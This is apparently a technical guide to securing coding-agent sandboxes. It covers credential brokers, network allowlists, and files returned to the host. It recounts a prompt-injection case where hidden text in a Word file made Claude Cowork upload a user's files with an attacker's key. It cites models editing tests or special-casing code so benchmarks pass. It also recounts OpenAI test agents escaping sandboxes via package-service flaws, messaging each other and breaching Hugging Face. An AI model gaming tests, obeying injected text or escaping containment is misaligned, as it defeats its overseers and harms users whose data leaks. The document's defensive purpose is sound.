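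The answers should therefore be absent, which takes some care when the task comes with a repository. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the agent has no network access, and Epoch removes all history later than the bug report. Removing history piecemeal can leave some of it behind. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a benchmark whose makers cleaned up the other branches but left tags, which are named pointers to particular versions and may lead to the solution. Exporting the files as they stood on the right date and starting a fresh history avoids the problem.

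Scoring code also belongs outside the sandbox, although the agent can have a copy of the tests to work with. On SWE-bench Verified, five models in CAISI's records edited the test files, each on one or two tasks. None gained anything, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. But keeping the scoring code outside doesn't fix tests that check too little. On five tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the original tests without properly fixing the bug, by deleting checks from the program or adding special cases that suited the tests.

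The company's tests serve as its scoring code, because colleagues use them to help decide whether to merge the agent's change. The agent may run and edit a copy of the tests, but a build server outside the sandbox should then run the versions from the main branch, so that the agent cannot hide the leap-day bug by weakening the test that would catch it.

### Where the agent loop runs

Developers also have to decide where to run the agent loop, which holds the API key billed for model calls, the whole conversation, and often connections to other tools. There are three common arrangements.

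The whole agent can run inside one sandbox. Red Hat, a software company that is adding agent sandboxes to its AI platform, recommends this for developers' laptops and build servers, where the host holds real credentials that the agent should never see. This setup is simple and protects the host from the loop's own tools as well as from generated code. However, the loop and the code then share everything, and Ubl and Arora object that a package script in such a sandbox can steal any credentials the loop holds. Red Hat addresses this by giving the agent no credentials and having a proxy outside the sandbox supply them. The script could still send requests through that proxy, though, and might be able to tamper with the loop.

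Alternatively, a team can sandbox only the generated code and run the agent loop on a laptop or an ordinary server with full access. This is quick to add to an existing agent. Red Hat calls it a reasonable starting point but advises teams with production systems to move on from it, because the loop remains exposed. The loop passes hostile text to the model, and any tool the model can call outside the sandbox runs with the loop's access.

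In the last arrangement, the loop and the code run in separate sandboxes. The loop's sandbox holds the model key, and the code's sandbox holds the project. A malicious install script can't read the model key, and an injected prompt that misuses one of the loop's tools doesn't expose an engineer's home directory. Separation also helps when a sandbox crashes, according to OpenAI, because the loop can continue the job in a new one if the team keeps the agent's state outside.

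Two environments are more work to run than one. Ubl and Arora call the change straightforward, since the loop already passes each command to another program and can just as easily send it to another machine. They work for Vercel, which sells both kinds of environment, so they may be optimistic. They also say that compatibility problems keep most people from using sandboxes on desktop computers, and that separation is more practical in the cloud. None of these companies reports how often security incidents occur under each arrangement, so the arguments for each rest on reasoning about what each part of the system can access.

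Cowork is a useful example because Anthropic moved its agent loop out of the virtual machine in a working product. While the loop ran inside, it ran as an ordinary user and had no information about any sandbox, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. After the move, Claude could still reply when the virtual machine failed to start, and could help find the fault. However, Anthropic gave up the safety of keeping every part of the agent inside one boundary.

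Anthropic moved local MCP servers, the connectors that run on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine updated, and some could not work at all because they needed local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which to allow.

Anthropic's judgment that moving the loop reduced security only slightly is fair for generated code, but less reassuring for someone with powerful local connectors. If an injected prompt gets Claude to call a database connector on the host, the call bypasses the virtual machine and is limited only by the connector's own restrictions. Anyone copying this design therefore has to decide separately for each connector whether to keep it outside the virtual machine.

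Separate sandboxes are the best choice for the company because every job runs install scripts from strangers, and those scripts should not share an environment with the model key. The loop's sandbox should have only the tools this job uses.

### The company's resources, sorted

The agent cannot fix the bug without the private source code listed in the table, so a copy has to go inside the sandbox. That copy can leak just as the original can, and the company has to reduce the risk by limiting where the sandbox can connect.

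| Resource | Does the task need it? | Worst loss | Group | What code in the sandbox gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes | Publication | Copied in | The latest version, without older history |
| Engineer's SSH key | Only to make the clone | Every repository she can write to | Absent | Nothing; a program outside makes the clone first |
| Cloud credentials and the rest of her home directory | No | Her cloud account and unrelated projects | Absent | Nothing |
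| The customer's bug report | Yes | Little, but it may carry an injected prompt | Copied in | The text |
| Public packages | Yes | Little, but they may be malicious | Reachable through a service outside | Downloads from a permitted registry |
| Test database | Yes | Other engineers' work, if they share it | Copied in | A new database of invented invoices for each run |
| Test database password | Yes | One disposable database | Placed inside | A password that works for that database only |
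| Production database, its password and its backups | No | Customers' billing records | Absent | Nothing |
| Code-host token | Only to open the pull request | Unreviewed code in the product | Reachable through a service outside | A request to open a pull request in this repository |
| Tests that decide whether to merge | Yes | A bug that passes as fixed | Copied in | An editable copy; the build server runs the originals |
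| Cloud metadata service | No | Whatever the server's role permits | Absent | Nothing |
| Container manager's socket | No | Control of the host | Absent | Nothing |
| Model key | Only the loop needs it | Money, and use of the company's model account | Absent | Nothing; the key stays in the loop's sandbox |
| Sandbox policy | No | Every limit in this table | Absent | Nothing |
| Logs | Only to add entries | The evidence of what happened | Reachable through a service outside | Permission to add entries |

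## Letting the agent use a secret it cannot read

The company's agent needs a code-host token to open its pull request, but no code in the sandbox should be able to read that token. A credential broker outside the sandbox therefore adds the token to approved requests.

A malicious package can easily find a readable token. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which a malicious npm package searched developers' machines for `.env` files, SSH keys and tokens. The package looked for a coding agent already installed on the machine and used it to run the search, so it didn't need its own scanner.

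### One request through the broker

Suppose the company keeps its code on GitHub, and the agent has fixed the leap-day bug and pushed its branch. A brokered request to open the pull request then goes like this:

1. A command in the sandbox writes a request to GitHub's API, asking for a new pull request in the billing repository. Where the token belongs, it puts a placeholder. In Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, Docker's *Manage credentials* gives the placeholder as `proxy-managed`.
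2. The request goes to the broker, a proxy on the host that passes on the sandbox's network traffic.
3. The broker checks the destination and the operation. If the request named another repository, or asked to merge instead of open, the broker would refuse it.
4. The broker fetches the token from the host's keychain and writes it over the placeholder.
5. The broker sends the completed request to GitHub, which treats it like any other request from the token's owner.
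6. GitHub's answer, including the number of the new pull request, goes back through the broker to the command.

Web requests carry keys in headers, which are labelled lines at the top of the request. Ubl and Arora note that when a proxy overwrites a header, code in the sandbox also can't use that header to send a key of its own. The attacker who got files out of Claude Cowork relied on his own access key, which he supplied in hidden instructions. If a broker had replaced it with the user's key, the files would have gone to the user's own account. Some services accept a key in more than one header, so a broker should also remove any login header it did not write.

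Responses need checking too, since some operations return secrets. For example, signing in through OAuth, a common login protocol, returns a new token. Docker's proxy normally hides that token from the sandbox, but a kit's author can turn this protection off (a kit is a packaged configuration for an agent).

Many brokers check less than this example. Docker's built-in GitHub service matches requests by domain and adds the token to those sent to any of six domains. Docker suggests supplying the token with the command `gh auth token`, which prints the engineer's own login token for GitHub's command-line program. That token usually works in every repository she can write to. A package script in the sandbox could not read the token, but could use it to delete a branch in an unrelated project.

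### Why the broker must decrypt the traffic

A program in the sandbox normally encrypts its request so that only GitHub can read it. A proxy between them can see which host the request is going to, but it can't distinguish opening a pull request from merging one or insert a token. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that to do either, the proxy has to decrypt the request, inspect or edit it, and encrypt it again before forwarding it to GitHub.

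The program will send its request to the proxy only if it accepts the proxy as GitHub. Programs identify a server by its certificate, which must be signed by an authority they trust. The company therefore creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. The proxy can then issue a certificate for each site whose traffic it needs to read.

This requires a lot of trust in the broker, which can read everything the sandbox exchanges with those sites, including source code. Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the authority, so only the sandbox should trust it, not the engineer's laptop. The broker must also check GitHub's real certificate, because the program in the sandbox no longer can. Otherwise, the broker could give the token to an impostor.

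The way the broker fetches the key can create another weakness. Docker's tool can run a command on the host that prints the secret. Docker tells users to keep the program that the command runs outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could replace the program, and the broker would run the replacement on the host.

Most common tools, including npm and git, follow the standard settings that route traffic through a proxy. Anthropic warns that some software ignores them, including Node.js's `fetch()` function unless the user changes a setting. If the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox, requests from that software will fail, which is safe but can take an engineer a while to diagnose.

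### Alternatives to a decrypting proxy

#### A narrow tool outside the sandbox

A team can avoid decrypting traffic by giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic gives the example of a git tool that takes the agent's commands and forwards them to a service on the host, which logs in to the remote repository. That service makes its own encrypted connection, so the sandbox doesn't need a special certificate.

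A tool can also offer far fewer operations than the API behind it. GitHub's API has hundreds, but the company's tool needs only the few that produce a pull request in one repository. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends exposing "the narrowest operation-specific interface" to keep a permitted service from becoming an escape path. A proxy will serve any program in the sandbox that sends an acceptable request. But if only the agent loop's sandbox can reach the tool, an install script in the code's sandbox can't call it directly and would have to influence the model first.

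On the other hand, somebody has to write and maintain each tool, and ordinary programs like `npm install`, which connects to a package registry itself, can't use it. Like Cowork's local connectors, the tool also handles hostile text outside the sandbox, so it should pass the pull request's title and description to GitHub as plain data and never include them in a shell command.

#### A short-lived token for one repository

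Putting a weak token in the sandbox is simpler than running a proxy, and every program can use the token. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that cover one repository, carry only selected permissions and expire after an hour. A malicious script can still copy such a token, so the company needs to consider what a thief could do with it in that hour.

An experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, reported in Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), suggests that attackers can exploit a leaked key quickly. The researchers published 300 software images containing decoy keys on public registries. In the first batch of 100, bots used more than half of the Amazon cloud keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. The OpenAI keys were tested a little, then left unused for weeks. About a month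 after the last image was published, one of them received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had resold it.

A one-hour expiry would have prevented only the late use. Narrow permissions did better, as nobody ran up a model bill with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second batch that had restricted permissions. The bots were searching public registries, but a thief who receives a key directly from a malicious script has no reason to be slower. The company should first restrict what the token can do, and then shorten its life.

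The key that OpenAI leaves readable in the sandbox can only connect environments. A sandbox often needs a readable key like this because it has to identify itself before anyone can give it further access. Someone who steals the key might still be able to connect their own environment, so the company should revoke it if it leaks. For all other access, OpenAI suggests an external proxy that adds credentials, also with limited permissions, to requests for approved destinations.

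#### Secrets for set-up only

Some secrets are needed only during sandbox setup. If the billing project used a private package, the sandbox would need a registry password to download it, but the agent would not need it afterwards. Docker lets the author of a kit mark a credential for the installation phase. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops adding credentials to requests for domains that only the installation used, so a prompt injected later cannot make the agent misuse the registry password.

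This does not protect against the packages themselves, since their install scripts normally run while the credential is still available. The company could download everything first with scripts turned off, withdraw the credential, and then run the scripts. It should also check that the credential has been withdrawn, because in Docker's system a domain keeps receiving credentials if any credential for the later phase uses that domain, even one for a different service. Putting the raw password in the sandbox instead of brokering it may leave the password in a settings file after set-up. Git, for example, stores a token in its settings file if the token was included in the clone URL.

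The company can't handle its pull-request token this way, because the agent needs it at the end of the job.

#### A forwarded signing service

An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that holds private keys and uses them to sign login requests. Docker Sandboxes can forward a connection from the host's SSH agent into the virtual machine. Code inside can then request signatures, but Docker says the private keys stay on the host. Git works as usual with this setup, and no proxy has to decrypt anything.

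However, the login request that the SSH agent signs doesn't identify the repository. If the SSH agent holds the engineer's own key, code in the sandbox can log in as her and write to any of her repositories on the code host. Docker also offers forwarding for signing commits, so a malicious script could use her key to sign a change she has never read. The company can reduce both risks by running a separate SSH agent that holds only a deploy key, which GitHub ties to one repository. A deploy key can push the branch, but opening the pull request still requires a token.

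### The confused deputy

A broker can hide a key from the agent without preventing misuse of the key, because the broker receives the same request whether the engineer's task, an injected comment or a package script caused it.

Norm Hardy described this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared commercial computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named a file in the same directory that held the computer's billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

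Hardy explained that the compiler acted for both the operator and the user, with authority from each. It used the operator's authority to carry out a user's instruction, and the system gave it no way to specify which authority to use. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user then has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records has no capability for them.

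A credential broker is open to the same confusion, because it uses the company's authority to carry out instructions from code in the sandbox. If the token covers several repositories and the code can name any of them, a package script can choose one unrelated to the job. The company can apply Hardy's idea by tying the connection it opens for each job to one repository, so that the code can't name another.

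An agent can also get the services behind a broker to misuse their own access. GitLab similarly says that an agent that takes over a service on an allowlist gains that service's network access. When the company's agent opens a pull request, the build server runs the changed code, so that server shouldn't hold valuable secrets during the run.

### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

On 30 November 2026, Docker released version 0.55.0 of Docker Sandboxes to fix CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in its broker that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs had discovered. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, Kennedy explains that once a developer had approved a third-party kit, a later update to the kit could send the developer's real key to an attacker. The broker on the host sent the key directly, so the key never entered the virtual machine.

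A kit states which services it uses and which domains should receive each key. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker's tool asks for approval and records the approved domains. Docker's documentation says that the tool asks again if a kit requests domains the approval doesn't cover, but the affected versions failed to enforce this. *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the fullest press account, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on later runs the tool checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not the destination. The log then showed an ordinary permitted connection, with no record that the broker had added a key.

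The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Version 0.55.0 sends API keys and OAuth credentials only to the destinations the developer approved for each, and treats an approval that lists no destination as missing.

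According to PCQuest, the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review the approvals they have given, and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. Waiting for suspicious activity is too weak a precaution for anyone who updated a third-party kit on an affected version. The log did not show when the broker added a key, so a log with nothing suspicious in it is poor evidence that the key is safe, and replacing a key is easy compared with dealing with a stolen one.

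The broker was a confused deputy. Its authority came from the developer's approval, but the kit's update determined where it sent the key. According to Docker's documentation, a kit's injection rules and network permissions also limit which requests can carry a credential, but the kit's author writes both and can change them in the same update.

A GitHub token with fewer permissions would have reduced the damage, because a thief could use only the permissions it carried. Finding the flaw took a security researcher, but now that Endor Labs has published it, anyone who controls a kit the user has already approved can exploit it on a machine that hasn't been updated.

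The flaw is still a weak argument against brokering. If the keys had been inside the virtual machine, any malicious package could have read them on any run, even if Docker's software had no flaw. With the broker, an attacker needed both a bug and a kit the developer had approved. But a team that adopts a broker has to update and test it as carefully as the sandbox.

### Rules for the company's repository token

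The company's best option is a small tool outside the sandbox that holds a token issued for a single job. The token lets the tool push branches and open pull requests in the billing repository only, and it expires after an hour.

The token's permissions can't enforce every limit the company wants. On GitHub, the permission that lets a token push a branch also lets it merge a pull request. So the broker has to refuse merges, and the company should set GitHub to require a colleague's approval before anything enters the main branch. That setting would still apply if the token leaked.

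| Request | Broker's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Push the agent's changes | Allow, to one branch that the broker names | The code cannot overwrite the main branch or a colleague's work |
| Open a pull request | Allow once, from that branch into the main branch | The code supplies only a title and a description |
| Read test results for that pull request | Allow | The agent may need to correct its fix |
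| Approve or merge a pull request | Refuse | A colleague has to decide |
| Delete a branch or rewrite its history | Refuse | The job never requires it, and an agent could pick the wrong branch |
| Comment on the customer's issue | Refuse | A comment could show source code to whoever planted an injected prompt |
| Create keys or tokens, or change repository settings | Refuse | The access could outlast the job |
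| Anything else | Refuse | Nobody has approved it |

The broker takes GitHub's address and the repository's name only from its own settings, which are stored outside the sandbox, and never from a request, a package or a file in the repository. It does not follow a redirect to another host while carrying the token. A person at the company must approve each new destination or operation, even if the tool that needs it already has approval for something else.

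The broker accepts requests only over the connection the company opened for this job, preferably from the agent loop's sandbox. When the job ends, the company closes the connection and revokes the token. If the broker can't read its rules or identify the job, it refuses the request. Similarly, if Docker Sandboxes has no recorded approval for a third-party kit and nobody is there to give one, it starts the sandbox but withholds the credential.

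If the company uses Docker's tool for other secrets, it should not also store a general GitHub token there, because Docker makes stored service secrets available to every sandbox by default. A secret set for one sandbox overrides the general one, but removing it makes the general one available to that sandbox again. An engineer who removes a sandbox's secret to withdraw access might therefore give it broader access.

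For every request, the broker logs the job, the operation, the destination, its decision, and an identifier for the token it added, but never the token itself. Such a log would have let a developer who used an affected version of Docker Sandboxes check where the keys went.

Even under these rules, hostile code can put a harmful change in the pull request and describe it as a bug fix. The broker cannot detect this, so the company still depends on the build server's tests and on a colleague who reads the change as well as its description.

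## Limiting where the code can connect

The pull-request tool keeps the company's token away from a malicious install script. The script can still read the billing product's source code, and whether that code leaks depends mostly on where the sandbox lets the script connect.

### How much network access the job needs

The strictest choice is no network. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container without one, where direct connections and name lookups both fail. A script inside can't send anything out, but the agent also can't install a missing package, query a shared database or look up an error message. A surprising amount of coding work is still possible. In the company's job, a program outside the sandbox clones the repository and the test database runs inside, so packages are the only thing the tests need from elsewhere. The company could put those in the sandbox's image beforehand,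 which would work until a bug fix needed a new library.

A fixed allowlist, enforced by a proxy outside the sandbox, is looser. It allows package installs again, but not open-ended browsing or connections from programs that can't use a web proxy. According to Anthropic's documentation, plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host. Docker's proxy also blocks raw TCP and UDP connections.

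This is another reason for the company to keep its test database inside the sandbox. If the tests used the shared database, the driver would fail, and Anthropic's remedy is to run the test command outside the sandbox with the engineer's full access. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox gets its own private `localhost`, so the test script has to start the database itself.

The most selective option is a proxy that checks what each request does as well as where it goes. The company could then allow downloads from the public npm registry but refuse uploads. Anyone with an account can publish a package there, so a rule that permits the registry's host name lets the agent install packages but also lets a script publish the company's source code under somebody else's account. To see what a request does, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, as a credential broker does. Someone also has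 to write rules for each service, and harmless requests that nobody anticipated will fail.

### Enforcing the rule outside the code's control

Most programs find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which a malicious script can ignore. The proxy therefore controls outgoing traffic only if there is no other route out. Claude Code's sandbox removes the other routes on Linux by running each command in a network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, it has the operating system block connections that don't go to the proxy. A virtual machine can be set up without an external network interface, leaving only a private channel to a proxy on its host. For a cloud server, Anthropic recommends a private network with no internet gateway and firewall rules that permit connections only to the proxy.

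The code also must not be able to get the list changed. By default, Claude Code asks the engineer when a command needs a new host, and the engineer can choose to allow that host in future sessions too. In auto mode, the model names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approved host stays open only while that command runs, which limits the damage from a bad decision. But if an injected prompt influenced the command, it probably influenced the choice of hosts too.

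In the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands connect to unlisted hosts unless somebody has locked the list. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks unlisted hosts in every mode, and a company using this sandbox should turn it on. The setting covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so an agent may still be able to request any page after a team locks down the shell.

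### What a host name doesn't reveal

By default, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies. It doesn't decrypt the connection, so it can't check whose account the program is using or what it is sending. Some permitted hosts carry content from millions of people. Anthropic and Docker warn that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` gives code a way to send data out, since an attacker can have a repository there too.

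The host name can also be misleading. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted site when it opens the connection, then names a different site inside the encrypted part. This can work when one content delivery network serves both sites. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names, but one that reads only the first can't detect the mismatch.

Even when code gives the real name of a permitted domain, it can reach an unexpected machine, because whoever controls a domain decides which address it points to. That address could be inside the company's network. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to a local address, such as that of the laptop itself or the cloud metadata service. It still connects if the name resolves to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, which many companies use for internal services. It also skips the check when it forwards traffic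 through a corporate proxy, because that proxy does the lookup. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. A company that wants its internal systems out of reach should also block private addresses at a firewall.

DNS lookups need the same control. If sandboxed code can look up any domain name, it can send data to an attacker's server by putting the data in the name. Claude Code's proxy avoids this by looking up a name only after confirming that the allowlist permits it.

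Host-name filtering is still worth having. It stops a script from sending stolen files to its author's own server, which is the simplest way to steal them and probably the most common. It does much less against an attacker who has studied the list of allowed hosts.

### The Claude Cowork leak

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how an attacker could steal a user's files through an address that Cowork had to permit. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and then adds a Word file found online. The file appears to contain instructions for analysing property, but it also has a hidden instruction, in tiny white letters, for Claude to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's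 key.

Claude did so without asking for approval. The virtual machine blocked almost every outside domain, but `api.anthropic.com` was on the allowlist and the proxy checked only the destination, so the request went through. The attacker could then open his own account and ask Claude questions about the victim's loan estimate, which included part of a Social Security number.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to send out customer records in the same way. A better model would therefore have reduced the risk but not removed it. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report but not fixed the problem.

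After the leak, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the code every function the permitted service offers. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but allowing its own address also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's. Before adding an entry, a team should ask what someone with their own account could do at that address. A service that stores files, publishes pages or forwards messages can usually carry data to an outsider.

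Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy that decrypts traffic to its service and accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the internet on the caller's behalf, because the code might otherwise have reached other hosts through a permitted one.

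Anthropic runs the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, whereas a proxy inside the virtual machine can identify where the request came from. A check there should stop an agent misled by an injected prompt, but it would protect less against code that gained administrative control of the virtual machine. A team building something similar could put the check on the host, which can also identify the virtual machine that sent each request.

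### How OpenAI's agents got out through a package service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access to download packages, and the agents exploited flaws in it to send other requests through it.

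OpenAI had set up the package service partly for safety. According to its technical report, it wanted to let agents install packages without contacting public registries directly. The block on direct connections seems to have worked. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that ran its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls, evidently enforced outside that machine, refused the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to reach and which had flaws of its own.

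OpenAI had already tried to close this route. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory in late May, and by the end of June they had administrative control of the service. On 4 July, they used it so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the login that many jobs shared, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

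The package service also connected agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could leave messages on the main board using only the permissions for installing packages, without exploiting a flaw.

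METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of how the agents reached the internet comes mainly from OpenAI. But JFrog, which makes Artifactory, confirms that it worked with OpenAI to fix previously unknown flaws.

An agent fixing a company's billing bug is unlikely to do this. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, many of which may have had no solution. But JFrog published further Artifactory flaws in late August, including a critical one that could give an outsider administrative access. Any malicious package that can reach an outdated copy of the service could try to exploit them.

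### Making a permitted service safer to reach

JFrog argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, and reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog has an interest in how people judge its product, but fast updates do protect against attackers who reuse published flaws. They are not enough against a model that can find another flaw within days, so defenders also have to limit what the service can do after someone has broken into it.

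The company should first block every function that the job doesn't need. Installing packages requires only downloads, so the sandbox should have no access to the package service's uploads, user accounts, plugins or settings. The best place to enforce this is a separate proxy in front of the service, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the service's own permission checks would still have to get past the proxy. Jobs also should not share a login. In OpenAI's case, agents used a shared login to leave files for one another, and later exploited a flaw that gave that login administrator rights.

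The service's own connections matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI barred high-risk jobs from "transitive" internet access, meaning access through another system. It now enforces network limits separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a failure in one doesn't let code reach the internet. High-risk jobs can still use a cached internet service for specific tasks, and such a service also needs limits on the operations it allows. OpenAI had provided an earlier web cache so that jobs could read internet content. In May, agents in an unrelated research job used that cache to reach the internet, found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository.

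For packages, the company can use separate programs for the two functions that Artifactory combined, which are fetching packages from the internet and serving them to the sandbox. The first program has internet access, copies approved packages into a store, and accepts no requests from the sandbox. The store serves those packages to the sandbox, and a firewall stops the store from opening connections. Someone who takes over the store can then tamper with packages, which is serious, but can't use the store to reach the internet. The store also shouldn't create anything in response to a download request, so that one job can't leave messages for another.

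Unusual traffic is fairly easy to recognise at a package store because normal use is regular. A job downloads a known set of packages near the start and then mostly stops. Attempted uploads, requests for things that aren't packages, and thousands of requests in an hour all deserve attention. OpenAI now monitors even its approved connections for intrusions, for data leaving and for abnormal volume.

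Somebody also has to act on the alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning at OpenAI, and staff traced it to agents using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

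More generally, the company should treat any service the sandbox can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. Teams tend to protect internal services lightly because only colleagues use them, but a malicious package in the sandbox can give an attacker access to them too. Each reachable service therefore needs prompt updates and proper logins, and should hold no valuable secrets.

### The company's allowlist

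The company already runs the agent loop and the generated code in separate sandboxes, so it can give each one a different list of allowed connections. Any connection not in the table is refused. Each entry names a port as well as a host because, in Claude Code's sandbox, an entry without a port allows every port on that host.

| Connection from | Destination | Permitted operations | Why the job needs it | What hostile code could still do |
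|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code's sandbox | The company's package store | Download packages already in the store | The tests need the project's dependencies | Attack the store, which has no route to the internet |
| Agent loop's sandbox | Code's sandbox | Run commands and collect their output | The agent has to edit and test the fix | Return text that contains an injected prompt |
| Agent loop's sandbox | The model provider's API | Model calls that carry the company's key | The loop can't work without the model | Send the provider anything the agent can read |
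| Agent loop's sandbox | The pull-request tool | The few operations the tool offers | Colleagues have to receive the fix | Show colleagues a harmful change or misleading text |
| Both sandboxes | The log store | Add entries | The company needs a record of the job | Fill the log with false entries or source code |

The code's sandbox has no route to the internet, because it runs third-party install scripts next to the source code. These scripts can send data only to systems the company runs. The test database doesn't need to be on the list of allowed destinations, because the tests reach it inside the sandbox.

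The model provider is the only outside party on the list, and the Cowork leak came through this kind of entry, so the company should check more than the host name. It can do this for Claude Code without installing a special certificate, because Anthropic provides a setting that sends model calls unencrypted to a proxy the team chooses. The proxy can block any request that carries another key, uploads a file or would make the provider fetch a web page, and encrypt and forward the rest. It can't keep source code from the provider, because the model needs to see the code to fix the bug. The company has to decide whether it trusts the provider with that code before it uses the agent.

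The company keeps its code on GitHub, but GitHub isn't in the table because a program outside the sandbox clones the code and the pull-request tool makes its own connection to one repository. Allowing `github.com` as well would let a script send the source code to any repository on the site. The public npm registry isn't in the table because the package store replaces it, and the issue tracker isn't there because the company copies the customer's report into the sandbox. This job doesn't need the production database or the rest of the internal network.

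Letting the agent write pull requests is safe only because the billing repository is private. In a public repository, anyone could read a pull request's description, so hostile code could use it to publish a secret or a customer's data.

The list will occasionally block something the agent needs. If the leap-day fix required a new date library, the download would fail and the agent would have to report which package it wanted. An engineer could then approve the exact version, and the program that fills the store would fetch it. This delays the job by perhaps a few minutes, or longer if nobody is at work. Teams whose agents constantly add packages may find this too slow and allow downloads straight from the public registry through a proxy that refuses uploads. However, a download request can carry a little data in the address it asks for, so their source code could still leak out.

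## Handling files that pass between the sandbox and the host

The company's allowlist helps keep its source code inside the sandbox, but the bug fix has to leave the sandbox before anyone can merge it. A file that leaves can do harm later if a program on the host runs it or reads settings from it.

### How a file gets code running outside

Suppose the engineer runs the agent in a virtual machine on her laptop and shares the project folder with it so that she can watch the edits appear. A malicious install script inside the virtual machine can't read her SSH key or contact its author's server, but it can write to the project folder. It leaves a repository hook there, which is a small program that Git runs automatically on actions such as a commit. When she next commits from her laptop, Git runs the hook outside the virtual machine with all her access.

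The virtual machine blocked everything it was set up to block, and its user may have deleted it hours before the harm began. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Pillar Security presented seven case studies in which trusted software outside the sandbox caused the failure, according to its chief executive in SC Media.

### Files that other programs run or obey

Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the files to check after an agent has had write access to a folder. Git hooks run on commits and pushes, build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json` run during a build or install, and workflow files run when someone pushes to the code host. Editor settings can start tasks as soon as someone opens the project. Hooks are the easiest to miss because Git keeps them in the `.git` folder, and `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, doesn't show them.

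Coding agents have settings files too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's command hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands run outside its built-in sandbox with the user's full access. A sandboxed session that can edit the settings can therefore add a command that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` act less directly, by influencing the next agent that reads them.

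NVIDIA lists blocking writes to all these configuration files among its mandatory controls. It argues that the agent program shouldn't even ask the user to approve such an edit, and that the user should have to change the file by hand. That seems right, given how readily the testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands.

Some agents protect part of this list by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only inside a folder it may otherwise edit. If `.git is a file that points to the real Git folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. As a result, the agent can't commit its own work from inside the sandbox.

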